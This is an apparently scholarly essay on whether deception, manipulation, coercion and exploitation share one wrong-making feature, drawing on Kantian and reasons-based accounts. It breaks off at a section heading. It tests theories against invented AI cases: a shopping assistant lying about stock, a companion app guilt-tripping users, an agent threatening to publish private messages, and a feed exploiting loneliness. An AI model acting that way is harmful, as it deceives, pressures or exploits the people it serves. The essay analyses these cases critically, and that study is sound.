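# Is there one wrong-making feature shared by impermissible AI influence?

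## The question, the four kinds of influence and the cases used to test the answers

Influence is any way of changing what a person believes, wants, feels or does. Teachers, advertisers, friends and recommendation algorithms all exert it, and most of it is unobjectionable. But people object when an AI system lies to a customer (deception), plays on a user's guilt (manipulation), threatens someone (coercion) or profits from a compulsion (exploitation). Philosophers disagree about whether these are four different wrongs or four ways of committing the same one.

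The answer affects what a regulator or a product team should look for. If every impermissible case shares one feature, a reviewer only needs to check for that feature. If the wrongs are separate, a system may pass a check for honesty and still coerce or exploit people. Some influence also troubles people before they have a word for it. In *Defining Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025) describes an experiment in which Facebook's data scientists altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week in 2012. Some users saw fewer posts with positive words, others saw fewer with negative words, and their own posts shifted the same way. The experiment caused widespread alarm, although the altered feeds contained no threats or invented posts.

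### Deception, manipulation, coercion and exploitation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Lying is only one way to deceive. In an example from Sunstein, an airline deceives with a true statement when it advertises a ticket at "just $199" without mentioning fees that bring the total to $299. Philosophers disagree about whether deception must be intentional. Someone who announces a talk on "Lewis", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, may unintentionally lead a listener to expect a talk on C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers call this deception, but many call it merely misleading. Thomas Carson loosens a different condition. On his definition, the deceiver need not believe the claim is false, but must not believe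 it is true. A man who assures a woman that a bridge is safe, with no idea of its condition, deceives her if the bridge is dangerous. Carson's definition applies more easily to software that produces sentences without any settled view of their truth, though it still requires an intention.

Manipulation is harder to define. Sunstein's grandmother, wanting a visit from her daughter-in-law, told her, "You really should visit us. We'll probably die soon." She was not trying to deceive anyone, but her daughter-in-law felt manipulated. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) lists ten manipulative tactics, including guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure, exaggeration and making people doubt their own judgement. Some of these work by trickery and others by pressure, and no definition that covers both is generally accepted. A working definition is influence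 that works by trickery, pressure or playing on a weakness, and that is neither plain reasoning nor coercion.

Coercion is the use of force or threats to control what a person does. An employer who will fire anyone who refuses to work on Saturdays coerces the staff, at least in a broad sense of the word. In *Coercion*, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener separates physical coercion, such as locking someone up, from volitional coercion, such as "Your money or your life", where the victim still acts. A threat is a proposal to make people worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they agree. Both definitions need a baseline for comparison. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article set the terms of the modern debate, imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating in return for a task. This is an offer compared with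 what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Similarly, if an app kept a user's old conversations only if the user upgraded, whether this was a threat or an offer would depend on whether the user was entitled to keep them anyway.

To exploit people is to take unfair advantage of them. The advantage must be unfair because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) points out, a chess player who exploits a gap in an opponent's defence does nothing wrong. A plumber exploits a customer by tripling the price on learning that water is coming through the ceiling. John Locke gave the example of a merchant who charges the captain of a distressed ship 5,000 pounds for an anchor that usually sells for 100. The captain consents and is better off with the anchor than without it, so exploitation requires neither harm nor a lack of consent. Theorists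 disagree about whether the unfairness lies in the terms, the procedure or a breach of the victim's rights.

These categories overlap. Many philosophers treat deception as a form of manipulation, though for legal purposes Sunstein favours a definition of manipulation that excludes lies and deception. A friend who threatens to sulk or end the friendship falls somewhere between manipulation and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coercion stipulates that mere disapproval, emotional manipulation and wheedling do not count as coercion. Exploitation can overlap with all the others, because people can take unfair advantage of someone by lying or making threats. But Locke's merchant can exploit the captain without doing either.

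### Wrong-making features and strengths of wrong

A wrong-making feature of an act explains why the act is wrong. A pickpocket may wear gloves and work in crowds, but neither fact makes picking pockets wrong. The philosopher Sophie Gibert (2023) applies this distinction to manipulation in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, where she writes that an act of manipulation can be wrong because of its other bad effects and not because it is manipulative. For example, goading a friend into driving drunk is wrong partly because it endangers people on the road, and persuading the friend with arguments would endanger them just as much.

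An act can also be wrong in a stronger or a weaker sense. It is wrong all things considered if it is still wrong when every relevant reason is taken into account. It is pro tanto wrong if something counts morally against it, even if other reasons outweigh that objection. In Noggle's example, an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. If manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, the interrogator may go ahead but should still prefer an honest method that works as well. If the terrorist's conduct cancels the objection, the interrogator has no such reason to prefer honesty.

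W. Jared Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, uses a broader term, "wrong by default", which leaves room for both possibilities. An act is wrong by default if it is wrong simply because of the kind of act it is, unless an exception or an exemption applies. An exception outweighs the objection to the act but does not remove it. Someone who breaks a promise to save many lives acts rightly, yet the other party's claim stays in force and an apology may be due. An exemption cancels the objection, which is why a boxer who loses by a knockout has no complaint, even though knocking a person out is wrong by default. One permissible lie or guilt trip therefore does not show that lying or guilt-tripping is innocent in itself. A critic also has to show that nothing about the situation outweighed or cancelled the objection.

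### What manipulation is, and why it is wrong

Noggle separates two easily confused questions. The identification question asks which forms of influence are manipulative, and the evaluation question asks when and why manipulation is wrong. The answer to one limits the answer to the other. Someone who defines manipulation as every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and also holds that manipulation is always wrong, must condemn almost everything people do to influence one another.

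Few philosophers define manipulation as wrongful influence, the way "murder" means wrongful homicide, though this would be the simplest way to link what manipulation is to whether it is wrong. One reason is that a critic who called a social media site manipulative would then be saying that it is bad without explaining why. Sunstein therefore defines manipulation first and judges it afterwards, and accepts that a doctor might rightly manipulate a patient into avoiding a serious health risk.

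Some writers doubt that manipulation can be defined. On their view, the things people call manipulation share a family resemblance but no single trait. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, argue that if no element is common to all manipulative acts, no single moral reason can count against all of them. The inference is sound, but it concerns manipulation as a whole. The wrongful cases might still share a feature that the innocent ones lack, and might share it with wrongful deception and coercion too. So the search for a common wrong can begin without an agreed definition of manipulation, provided it is based on cases.

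### Five invented cases

All five of these cases are invented, and each is as simple as possible so that few features are in play at once.

1. A shopping assistant on a retailer's website tells a customer that stock is nearly gone. The claim is false.
2. A companion app, a chatbot that people use for friendship or romance, makes a user feel guilty for saying goodbye.
3. An AI agent, a system that can take actions on someone's behalf, threatens to publish a person's private messages unless that person agrees to a deal.
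4. A feed learns that a user cannot stop scrolling when lonely at night, and serves more then. It tells the user nothing false and makes no threat.
5. A health chatbot describes the effects of smoking vividly and accurately.

The shopping assistant stands for deception, the companion app for manipulation, the threatening agent for coercion and the night-time feed for exploitation. The health chatbot is the permissible contrast. These cases are realistic. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, describe companies that deploy AI sales agents on their websites, companion apps with tens of millions of users, and the prospect of agents that could blackmail people. They warn that developers who want to monitor their systems for manipulative output must first define manipulation.

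Sunstein opens his discussion of manipulation with puzzle cases that include graphic warnings on cigarette packets, which the health chatbot resembles. A picture that frightens people whether or not there is anything to fear would be suspect. But smoking is dangerous, and Noggle holds that it does not seem manipulative to make people more afraid of something whose dangers they have underestimated. The chatbot is accurate, so by this standard it is not manipulative either.

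The feed raises a different problem, since perhaps nobody decided to prey on lonely people. Noggle discusses an algorithm like this, which tries out content and notifications and keeps whatever raises engagement. One could deny that manipulation requires intention, or hold that it does and conclude that the algorithm doesn't manipulate. Other philosophers say that such systems manipulate in a looser sense, or blame the designers for taking too little care. This dispute is about who or what manipulates, and it bears on blame. It doesn't settle what, if anything, is objectionable about how the feed affects the user, which one can ask even if the system has no intentions.

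### Four tests for a common feature

A proposed common feature must be present in every clear case of wrongful influence. Falsehood fails this test because, although the shopping assistant's claim is false, the agent's threat may be sincere and the feed contains no claims.

The shared feature must also be absent from permissible influence. Dressing well for a job interview therefore poses a problem for the proposal that the feature is non-rationality. One good suit is poor evidence of what someone is like from day to day, so its effect on the interviewer is largely non-rational, yet hardly anyone would call that influence wrong. The health chatbot poses the same problem for any view that condemns appeals to feeling as such.

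The feature must explain the wrong and not just rename it. Kiener reports that critics make a similar complaint about theories on which a proposal is coercive only if it is morally illegitimate, which they call circular. An explanation can also be informative but incomplete. The legal theorist Mitchell Berman holds that a threat is wrong because the threatened act is wrong. This fits the case of the AI agent, since publishing someone's private messages would be wrong anyway. It fits less well when a blackmailer threatens to report a real crime to the police, since reporting the crime is legitimate. Scott Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, argues that Berman's account is inadequate even for ordinary threats. A credible bluff, in which the speaker threatens a harm without meaning to carry it out, is likely to be worse than a false warning about harm from some other source, and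 wrong in a different way.

Finally, removing the feature should remove the wrong. The usual tests of this are disclosure and consent. If the shop convincingly told customers that its stock warnings were made up, nobody would form a false belief and the deception would end. Telling the person that the agent is making a threat changes nothing, because threats are made openly. Hiddenness therefore cannot be the feature all the cases share. Consent removes the boxer's complaint, but it does not obviously remove that of Locke's captain.

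This last test needs care because one act can be wrong in two ways. The wrong that remains after a feature is removed may be a second wrong that was there from the start. Parmer considers a negotiator who digs up a shameful episode from the other man's past to unsettle him. If the man has given up any complaint about manipulation by joining a hard-bargaining business, he can still complain about the invasion of his privacy.

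Each test relies on judgements about cases, and a theorist can reject those judgements. Suppose that Irving manipulates Tonya into keeping her own resolution not to return to an abusive partner. Someone who thinks that manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy, a person's capacity to direct their own life, may say that Irving does nothing wrong, not even pro tanto. This position is consistent, but many people think it would have been better to help her honestly. Jongepier and Klenk warn that philosophers' intuitions may reflect the Western, educated and rich societies that most philosophers come from. Judgements about the feed are less settled than those about the other four cases, so getting only the feed wrong counts less against a theory than excusing the threat does.

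### Three kinds of unity

Even a feature that did well on these tests might unite the wrongs only loosely. In the tightest kind of unity, the same feature makes the lie, the guilt trip, the threat and the feed wrong in the same way. In a looser kind, one general feature takes several forms. Poisoning and stabbing are both ways of injuring someone, and "injury" explains something about each, though a doctor would still need to know which had occurred. In the loosest kind, the wrongs share only a formal label. If "disrespect" means only "treating people in ways one should not", then all wrongful influence shows disrespect, but so does every other wrong done to anyone, and the label could not help a reviewer distinguish the feed from the health chatbot.

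Parmer allows that failing to respect someone as an equal could still be a real wrong-making feature, even if nobody can define it in non-moral terms. The important question is whether those who appeal to respect can say what it requires before they know the verdict on the case.

Sunstein's proposal in *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) is best read as a general wrong-making feature with several species, and it has two versions. In the Kantian version, lying to people, manipulating them and coercing them for their own good are wrong in much the same way, because each takes away their agency and is an affront to their dignity and autonomy. In the welfarist version, which looks to how well people's lives go, these acts are wrong because they replace the choices of the people who probably know most about their own situation with those of outsiders who know less. Kantians and welfarists can therefore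 agree that the shopping assistant and the threatening agent act wrongly while disagreeing about why. Exploitation is not on Sunstein's list and fits neither version easily, since Locke's captain knows all the facts and decides for himself that the anchor is worth 5,000 pounds.

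## The view that wrongful influence takes a person's decision away from them

On the agency view, lies, manipulation and coercion share a common wrong because they all take away a person's agency. This is Sunstein's Kantian account, and it draws on an argument by the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant that people have a right to decide whether to take part in what someone else is doing, and that lies and force both take that decision from them. If the agency view is right, the shopping assistant and the threatening agent commit the same wrong by different methods.

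In *What's Wrong With Lying?*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard makes the argument mainly through lies meant to benefit the person deceived. A malicious lie is wrong in several ways, which makes it hard to see what is wrong with lying itself. A kind lie between two people has no other fault, so anything wrong with it must come from the lying. *Evaluating Manipulation* similarly sets harm aside by grouping lies and manipulation with paternalistic coercion (forcing people to do something for their own good).

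### Using people and merely using them

Kant's Formula of Humanity says that one must treat humanity, in oneself or in anyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. The principle allows some uses of people, so what it forbids depends on what "merely" means. Korsgaard, for example, sees nothing wrong with a shopper using the clerk at the grocery store or a traveller using the friend who drives them to the airport.

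Taken literally, "treating someone merely as a means" describes an attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* discusses a rough definition from Derek Parfit, on which people use someone merely as a means if they regard that person as a tool and would do whatever best served their own aims. Parfit then imagines a gangster who thinks of a barista in this way. His attitude is ugly, but he buys his coffee and does her no wrong. If lies and threats are wrong because they treat people merely as means, then treating someone merely as a means must involve more than having a certain attitude toward them.

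Korsgaard looks instead at the position the victim ends up in. In her version of an example from Kant, a man asks a friend to lend him $50 and promises to repay it next week, knowing that he can't. The friend thinks she is making a short loan. She is in fact helping him keep her money indefinitely, and she never decided to do that, because she did not know he was proposing it.

Korsgaard thinks that someone who lies to a friend to borrow money wrongs her, even if she would gladly have given him the money. He wrongs her in the same way as a man who steals a woman's voter registration card, votes in her place, and then explains that he chose the candidate she preferred. The result is the same as if she had voted, but he has still wronged her.

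### The argument step by step

Korsgaard's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have a right to decide whether to contribute to someone else's ends.
2. To decide this, they need to know what is going on and to have power over their own actions.
3. Lies take away the knowledge, and force and threats take away the power.
4. Lies, force and threats therefore wrong people in the same way.

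The first premise is a moral claim that is easily confused with a factual one. Critics of paternalism often argue that each person is the best judge of their own good, which is also the basis of Sunstein's welfarist argument. Korsgaard replies that this is often untrue. People misjudge what will please them later, and if there are objective facts about what makes a life good, some people will know more of them than others. On the critics' argument, it would be fine for those experts to lie to everyone else. On the Kantian view, people have the right to run their own lives because the lives are theirs, however badly they do it. Korsgaard compares this with defending the right to vote on the ground that voters have to live with the result, which is true however foolishly they choose. That defence doesn't depend on the claim that voters choose good rulers, which may be false.

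Korsgaard's version of the premise gives everyone a say about any end to which their actions contribute. That seems too broad. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some young men lost on a mountain secretly follow a hiker who knows the way down. The hiker contributes to their end without any chance to decide whether to, yet it is hard to believe that they wrong him. Lina Papadaki's solution is to count only the choices that a person has a right to make. This gives the right answer in the hiker example, but we then have to work out which choices those are, and much of the explanation of why an influence is wrong comes from those rights.

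The second premise explains why the victim's attitude to the outcome does not matter. In *The Right to Lie* (1986), Korsgaard stresses Kant's remark that the victim of a false promise *cannot* agree to it, a stronger claim than that the victim would not. If the friend knows the promise is false and hands over the $50 anyway, she is making a gift or pretending to believe him, not accepting a false promise. Korsgaard's test is therefore whether what you are trying to do could still be what is really happening if the other person knew about it and had the power to stop it. If it could not, you are treating that person merely as a means.

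Onora O'Neill reaches much the same conclusion by appealing to consent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents her view, people can consent to something only if they could have prevented it by refusing. A customer who signs for a repair after the repairman lies about what is wrong with a refrigerator seems to agree, but has no opportunity to refuse the deception, since anyone who knew about the lie would not be deceived. A mugger's victim who hands over a wallet also seems to agree, and knows what is happening, but refusing would not prevent the robbery because the mugger would take the wallet by force.

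The third premise is that lying and force are parallel wrongs. Korsgaard writes that physical coercion treats someone's person as a tool, and lying treats someone's reason as a tool. The liar works out which statement will produce the wanted decision, then makes that statement. If the two wrongs are parallel, the same excuses should apply to both, and Korsgaard accepts this. Kant notoriously held that one may not lie even to a murderer who comes to the door asking where a friend is. Korsgaard imagines that the murderer hides his purpose, and argues that one may lie to him because people may resist lies with lies, just as they may resist force with force.

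Because Korsgaard sees lying as parallel to force, she also holds that a paternalistic lie is justified only where paternalistic force would be, for example with small children or people who are severely mentally ill. She describes a doctor who told a patient that he was probably dying. The patient killed himself, and the doctor resolved never to be so frank again. Korsgaard allows that the patient may have been unable to decide for himself, and she does not know whether the doctor had grounds for thinking so apart from the suicide. But she argues that disagreeing with the patient's decision is not evidence that he was unable to make it.

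Many people will accept that verdict and still doubt the parallel. If a man lied to his sister-in-law about where he would be one afternoon to keep a birthday party secret, most people would forgive him. They would not forgive him for locking her in a room until the party started, even though that would keep the secret equally well. A Kantian can reasonably answer that the two acts are wrong in the same way but to different degrees, but would then have to give up Korsgaard's claim that lies need the same justification as force.

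### From lies and force to manipulation

A guilt trip is harder to fit into this argument. The companion app's user can see that the guilt trip is meant to keep the conversation going, and can close the app, so the user doesn't obviously lack knowledge or power.

In *The Right to Lie*, Korsgaard holds that any attempt to control what people do, except by appealing to their reason, treats them merely as means. She includes tidying up an anecdote, or placing a certain emphasis, to be sure of getting the reaction one wants. This principle would cover the guilt trip, but it condemns too much, since it would also cover wearing a good suit to a job interview and much of ordinary tact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation links this problem to Kant's highly intellectual picture of rational agency, which might leave no legitimate role for appeals to emotion.

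The same entry quotes a narrower idea from Claudia Mills. She says a manipulator is interested in reasons only as "causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it gets the result. This view allows for emotional appeals. The health chatbot's description may frighten a smoker, but the danger is a good reason for fear. The companion app's plea that it will be lonely, however, keeps people talking whether or not it gives them any reason to stay. Sunstein similarly defines manipulation as influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice.

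Mills's remark is about the manipulator's interest in reasons, though, and someone can have that interest without wronging anyone. A salesman may tell the truth about a car only because the truth happens to sell it. He is no better than Parfit's gangster, but the customer hears good reasons and can use them to decide.

Massimo Renzo's 2025 account adds the condition that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The target either fails to do what there is reason to do, or does it for the wrong reason. Manipulation depends on the target's judgement and uses it for the manipulator's ends, whereas hypnosis would bypass it. The companion app works this way, if it works at all. Its user considers whether leaving would be unkind and stays because of a good disposition not to hurt others, while someone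 who did not care about others would log off.

In the lecture *Manipulation and Practical Agency*, Renzo argues that manipulation has elements of deception and coercion but is not reducible to either, because it interferes with people's agency in its own way. Deception, coercion and manipulation would then be three kinds of one general wrong, and a reviewer who checked only for lies and threats would miss manipulation.

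Manipulation for the target's own good seems to be a counterexample. When Irving manipulates Tonya into keeping her resolution to stay away from an abusive partner, he serves her ends, not his. Renzo replies that Irving still imposes an end of his own, that Tonya should achieve her goal. He cares about her happiness but does not treat her as free to choose whether and how to pursue it. The reply resembles Korsgaard's point about the stolen vote, and it explains why it would have been better to help Tonya honestly. But it also makes "the manipulator's ends" cover nearly everything, since a friend who reasons with Tonya also has the end that she should stay away. Unlike the friend, Irving interferes with how she responds to her reasons, so Renzo's account depends mainly on the interference rather than on whose end it serves.

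### How the view handles the five cases

The shopping assistant differs from the false promise because it conceals a fact about the stock, not the purpose of the transaction. The customer knows that the shop wants to sell things and may be happy to buy one. The 1986 version of Korsgaard's test still applies, because the assistant is trying to hurry the customer with an imaginary shortage and could not do so if the customer knew it was imaginary.

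The case of the threatening agent is also less simple than that of the mugger. If the person refuses the deal, the agent publishes the messages but does not get its deal. Refusing therefore stops the agent from using the person as it wanted to, which O'Neill's test seems to count as a real opportunity to dissent. A Kantian can reply that the person was entitled to refuse the deal *and* keep the messages private, and that the agent has removed this option. This reply is surely right, but it assumes an answer to what the person was entitled to beforehand, which is the same question of baselines that Nozick raised about threats and offers with his slave owner example.

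The versions of the view differ most on the companion app. On the simple argument from knowledge and power, the app's influence is wrong only if the user is unaware of what the app is doing. On Renzo's account, it is wrong if someone designed the farewell to make people misjudge what they owe to a piece of software. If the guilt is an unintended by-product, even Renzo's account does not straightforwardly apply.

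On the agency view, much of the verdict on the night-time feed depends on whether the user can stop. If stopping is just difficult, the user decides to scroll on, and there is little to object to. If the user is truly unable to stop, they lack power over the proceedings. The feed may not have caused that inability, but this is no defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which one person drugs a victim and another, who had no part in the drugging, commits an assault. The second person still plainly uses the victim merely as a means. There is some doubt, though, about whether the feed's operator uses the user at all. On the accounts in that entry, using people requires intentionally doing something to or with them, and the entry leaves open whether using information about someone, such as their activity on social media, counts.

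The health chatbot leaves the smoker informed and free to keep smoking, so it passes every version of the test except the widest. On that version, vivid emphasis chosen for its effect would be suspect.

### Do manipulated people still choose?

Sarah Buss argues that when manipulation is wrong, autonomy has little to do with why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides her 2005 argument into two parts. First, manipulators do not take away their victims' choices, because they rely on the victims to choose. Second, an autonomous person would not necessarily refuse to be manipulated, since much manipulation is harmless or even valuable. Buss's main example is romantic love, because courtship often involves behaviour that counts as manipulation and may even require it.

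The first part of the argument is a problem for the unqualified claim that liars take away people's choices. The friend in Korsgaard's example chose to hand over $50, but the decision she lost was whether to let the borrower keep it. Defenders of the agency view can therefore answer this objection in cases of lying if they specify which decision they mean. This answer is less convincing for the guilt trip, where the user may fully understand what staying involves. Renzo accepts that manipulated people keep their capacity to choose, and objects to the use that manipulators make of it. Others reply to Buss with a broader notion of autonomy, on which pressure and false beliefs reduce autonomy by making it harder for people to achieve the ends they have chosen. A weakness of this reply is that many other things reduce autonomy in that sense, including honest mistakes that nobody else caused.

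The second part of Buss's argument matters less to the search for a common wrong. If people welcome the exaggerations of courtship, a Kantian can say that they have decided to take part, and that this kind of manipulation is not wrongful. But people who welcome courtship don't necessarily welcome everything a suitor might do. Someone who enjoys flattery, for example, has not agreed to be lied to about whether the flatterer is married.

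Shlomo Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, goes further than Buss, arguing that no wrong-making feature, including disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation. Cohen counts calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means, so that a conversation goes more smoothly, as manipulation. If it is, then some manipulation is innocent, and Korsgaard's widest principle is false. A defender of the agency view could agree and apply the view only to wrongful manipulation. They would then have to explain why soothing a nervous guest doesn't take the guest's decisions away, while the companion app's farewell does take away the user's. Renzo's account gives an answer, since the guest's nerves were a poor guide to begin with and calming them may help the guest respond to good reasons.

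### What it means to be unable to consent

Korsgaard and O'Neill both rely on the claim that the victim *cannot* agree, or cannot share the influencer's end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives counterexamples to several interpretations of "cannot".

The claim that a victim cannot share the wrongdoer's end might mean that agreement is logically impossible. Someone who wants the borrower never to repay the money is making a gift, not a loan, so no lender can share the false promiser's end. This reading works for loans but not for muggings. A man might plan to give someone $100, then hand it over out of fear when that person, whom he doesn't recognise, pulls a gun on him. This is still a robbery, even though both men want the robber to have the money.

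It might instead mean that sharing the end would be irrational, given other aims the victim will not give up. A patient determined to attend his daughter's wedding cannot rationally share a surgeon's aim of removing his heart and lungs for transplant. This interpretation also excuses the lie about the birthday party, because the sister-in-law can share the aim of keeping the party secret. But two players who each want to finish the year as the top player cannot rationally share each other's aims either, and they do not wrong each other by competing fairly.

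O'Neill's own proposal, that people cannot consent if they have no opportunity to refuse, would count some permissible rescues as wrong. A jogger who has collapsed cannot refuse resuscitation, but a passer-by who gives it does nothing wrong. One could add that the person acting must have caused the victim's inability to refuse, but this would excuse someone who assaults a person whom somebody else has drugged. Other philosophers require actual consent, which is too strict because it would condemn a woman who moves into a stranger's shadow to keep the sun out of her own eyes.

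One can always add another condition, and some of the additions bring in moral notions, as Papadaki's did. Melissa Fahmy proposes that to use people merely as means is to use them in a way that violates a duty owed to them. This may well be true, but it cannot explain why lying is wrong, because one must already know that lying violates a duty. The agency view can explain something only if its defenders can say which decisions belong to a person before they judge the case. They can do this for lending money and for voting, but it is much less clear whether a person has a right to decide which post a feed shows next.

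### Exploitation with consent

Locke's captain knows the price of the anchor and decides to pay it. In a more disturbing example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mother cannot afford a good education for her children, and a rich man offers to pay for excellent schools if she will be his personal slave. He conceals nothing, and she will be no worse off than before if she refuses. If she accepts, she has decided to contribute to his end, knowing what it is. Many people nevertheless think he treats her merely as a means.

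One reply is that the mother did not really have power over the decision, because her alternatives were so poor. This has some plausibility, but if people with poor alternatives do not really decide, then the captain did not decide to buy the anchor, and someone who takes a dull job because the rent is due did not decide to take it. Korsgaard also warns against treating a choice one dislikes as evidence that the chooser was incompetent. Telling the mother that her choice did not count would be similarly disrespectful, even though the reply is meant to protect people like her.

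The second half of Kant's principle suggests a better reply. The principle forbids people to treat others merely as means, but it also requires them to treat others as ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on Kant's view someone can obey the prohibition and still act wrongly, for example by showing contempt for a person they are not using at all. The rich man might wrong the mother in that way, by failing to give her the respect she is due as a person. This reply keeps exploitation within Kantian ethics but separates it from lies and threats, because the mother's complaint is about what he asked of her, and she would have it even though the decision was hers.

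### Whether one ground can support different duties

Even lying and deception may differ more than Korsgaard allows. The philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil holds that the duty not to deceive is imperfect, while the duty not to lie is stricter. A perfect duty, as Korsgaard explains Kant's distinction, requires or forbids a particular action. An imperfect duty requires people to adopt an end, without specifying exactly what or how much they must do for it. The usual example is the duty to help others. No one has to help on every occasion, but someone who never helped anyone would not have adopted the end.

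Sunstein's airline example illustrates this difference. If the airline states that there are no extra fees when there are, it lies and breaks a strict duty. If it merely leaves the fees out of its advertisement, every word may be true. On an account like Pallikkathayil's, whether the omission is wrong would then depend on whether the airline has adopted the end that the relevant duty requires, and one misleading advertisement might not show whether it has. On Korsgaard's account, the two advertisements are much more alike, because in both the airline tries to get a decision out of customers by controlling what they believe.

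A strict duty not to lie and a looser duty not to mislead could still both be ways of respecting other people's capacity to choose ends through reason. Korsgaard derives both perfect and imperfect duties from the value of this capacity, which Kant calls humanity. Perfect duties arise because people must never pursue their own ends at the expense of someone else's capacity to choose, and imperfect duties arise because people must also make it one of their ends to preserve and develop that capacity.

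But two acts can violate the same principle without being wrong in the same way. The duty to help strangers also comes from the Formula of Humanity, yet few people think that walking past a beggar is wrong in the same way as lying to one. If Korsgaard is right that lies and force are wrong "in exactly the same way", the agency view identifies a single wrong-making feature in both. If Pallikkathayil is right, lying and misleading share only a failure to respect people's capacity to choose. A lie might then have more in common with a threat than with a misleading truth, assuming that the duty not to threaten people is strict, like the duty not to lie. A reviewer could then reject the shopping assistant's false stock warning without looking further, but would have to judge a merely misleading page by how the retailer generally treats its customers' judgement.

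## The view that wrongful influence makes people respond badly to reasons

Renzo's account of manipulation depends mainly on the claim that manipulators interfere with how people respond to their reasons. The reasoning view is an attempt to explain wrongful influence by that claim alone. On this view, influence is wrong because it makes people respond worse to reasons, or because the influencer does not care whether it does. A reason here is anything that counts in favour of believing, feeling or doing something. The risk of lung disease, for example, is a reason to stop smoking. If a chatbot pretends to be lonely, that gives its user no reason to stay up until two in the morning.

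Gibert offers counterexamples to the whole approach, and its defenders disagree among themselves about what responding badly to reasons involves. Most of them aim only to define manipulation, but each definition picks out something that might also be wrong with the shopping assistant's lie, the agent's threat or the night-time feed.

### Influence that bypasses reason

If manipulation literally bypasses reason, it changes what people do without any input from their deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a subliminal message urging people to "Drink Coke". Such messages probably don't work as well as people imagine, but they would clearly be manipulative if they did. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) tells a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly got him to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped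 towards the door.

Very little of what people ordinarily call manipulation works like this. The companion app's user thinks about whether leaving would be unkind. The shopping assistant's customer reasons well from a false premise, since it makes sense to buy now if stock is nearly gone.

A looser version of this view is that manipulation lets non-rational influences into people's deliberation. Joseph Raz writes that it "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". This covers guilt trips, but it is too broad, because it also covers wearing a good suit to a job interview. One could exempt feelings that are a rational response to a situation, but we would then need a way to identify them, which the idea of bypassing reason was supposed to provide.

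### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not conscious of and "couldn't easily become aware of". This explains how a surgeon might manipulate a patient without saying anything false. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. The figures are equivalent, but a patient may not notice that the wording affected the decision. The night-time feed also fits the definition if the user doesn't know it has learned when they are lonely. The definition also explains why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy, since people cannot examine an influence they don't notice.

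Some defenders of such framing say it is unavoidable. The surgeon has to give the figure in one form or the other, and a feed has to show posts in some order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the case of Jones, who is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Jones is not excused for choosing whom to bump and when just because some bumping was inevitable.

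The definition does not cover nagging. When a teenager asks for a new phone every day for a month, the parent knows exactly what is going on. Radim Belohrad suggests that manipulators hide their intentions rather than their influence, but the teenager's intention is obvious too.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply differently, according to Werner's *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024). They say that open influence is really either persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons, or coercion. The teenager's nagging seems to be neither, because the thirtieth request gives the parent no new reason to buy the phone, and the only threat is of another request. Marcia Baron takes a middle position, on which a very small amount of dishonesty can make a display of emotion manipulative. This could explain why the companion app is manipulative, since its show of sadness is false if it has no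 feelings, but it doesn't explain the teenager's case, because the teenager may want the phone exactly as much as it seems.

### Influence that fails to track reasons

Moti Gorin defines manipulation as a process of influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Roughly, an influence tracks reasons if it would have been different had the reasons been different. If a doctor recommends a drug because of a blood test, the recommendation tracks reasons, since a normal result would have changed it. But suppose the doctor recommends the drug because the manufacturer pays a commission. Even if this patient needs the drug, the recommendation doesn't track reasons, because the doctor would have made it anyway.

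Gorin's definition can explain cases where the target reasons well. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a politician who doesn't care about the environment but finds that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins office. The voters respond to good reasons, so if this is manipulation, as Klenk thinks, the fault lies in how the politician chose what to say, since the politician might have argued the opposite to a different electorate.

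It is less clear that the politician has wronged the voters. The politician is like a salesman who tells the truth about a car only because the truth happens to sell it, and the salesman's customer has little to complain about. If influence were wrong whenever it failed to track reasons, much honest selling would be wrong too.

Gorin's definition has trouble with pressure that creates a real reason. Klenk describes Mark, a terrible cook, who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. If he means it, she has a strong reason to eat and responds to it. One might object that she has no reason of the right kind, such as the food being good, but then the definition has to explain which reasons count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as a general problem, since reasons may be moral or self-interested, and may depend on the facts or on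 what the person believes.

### Manipulation as an induced mistake

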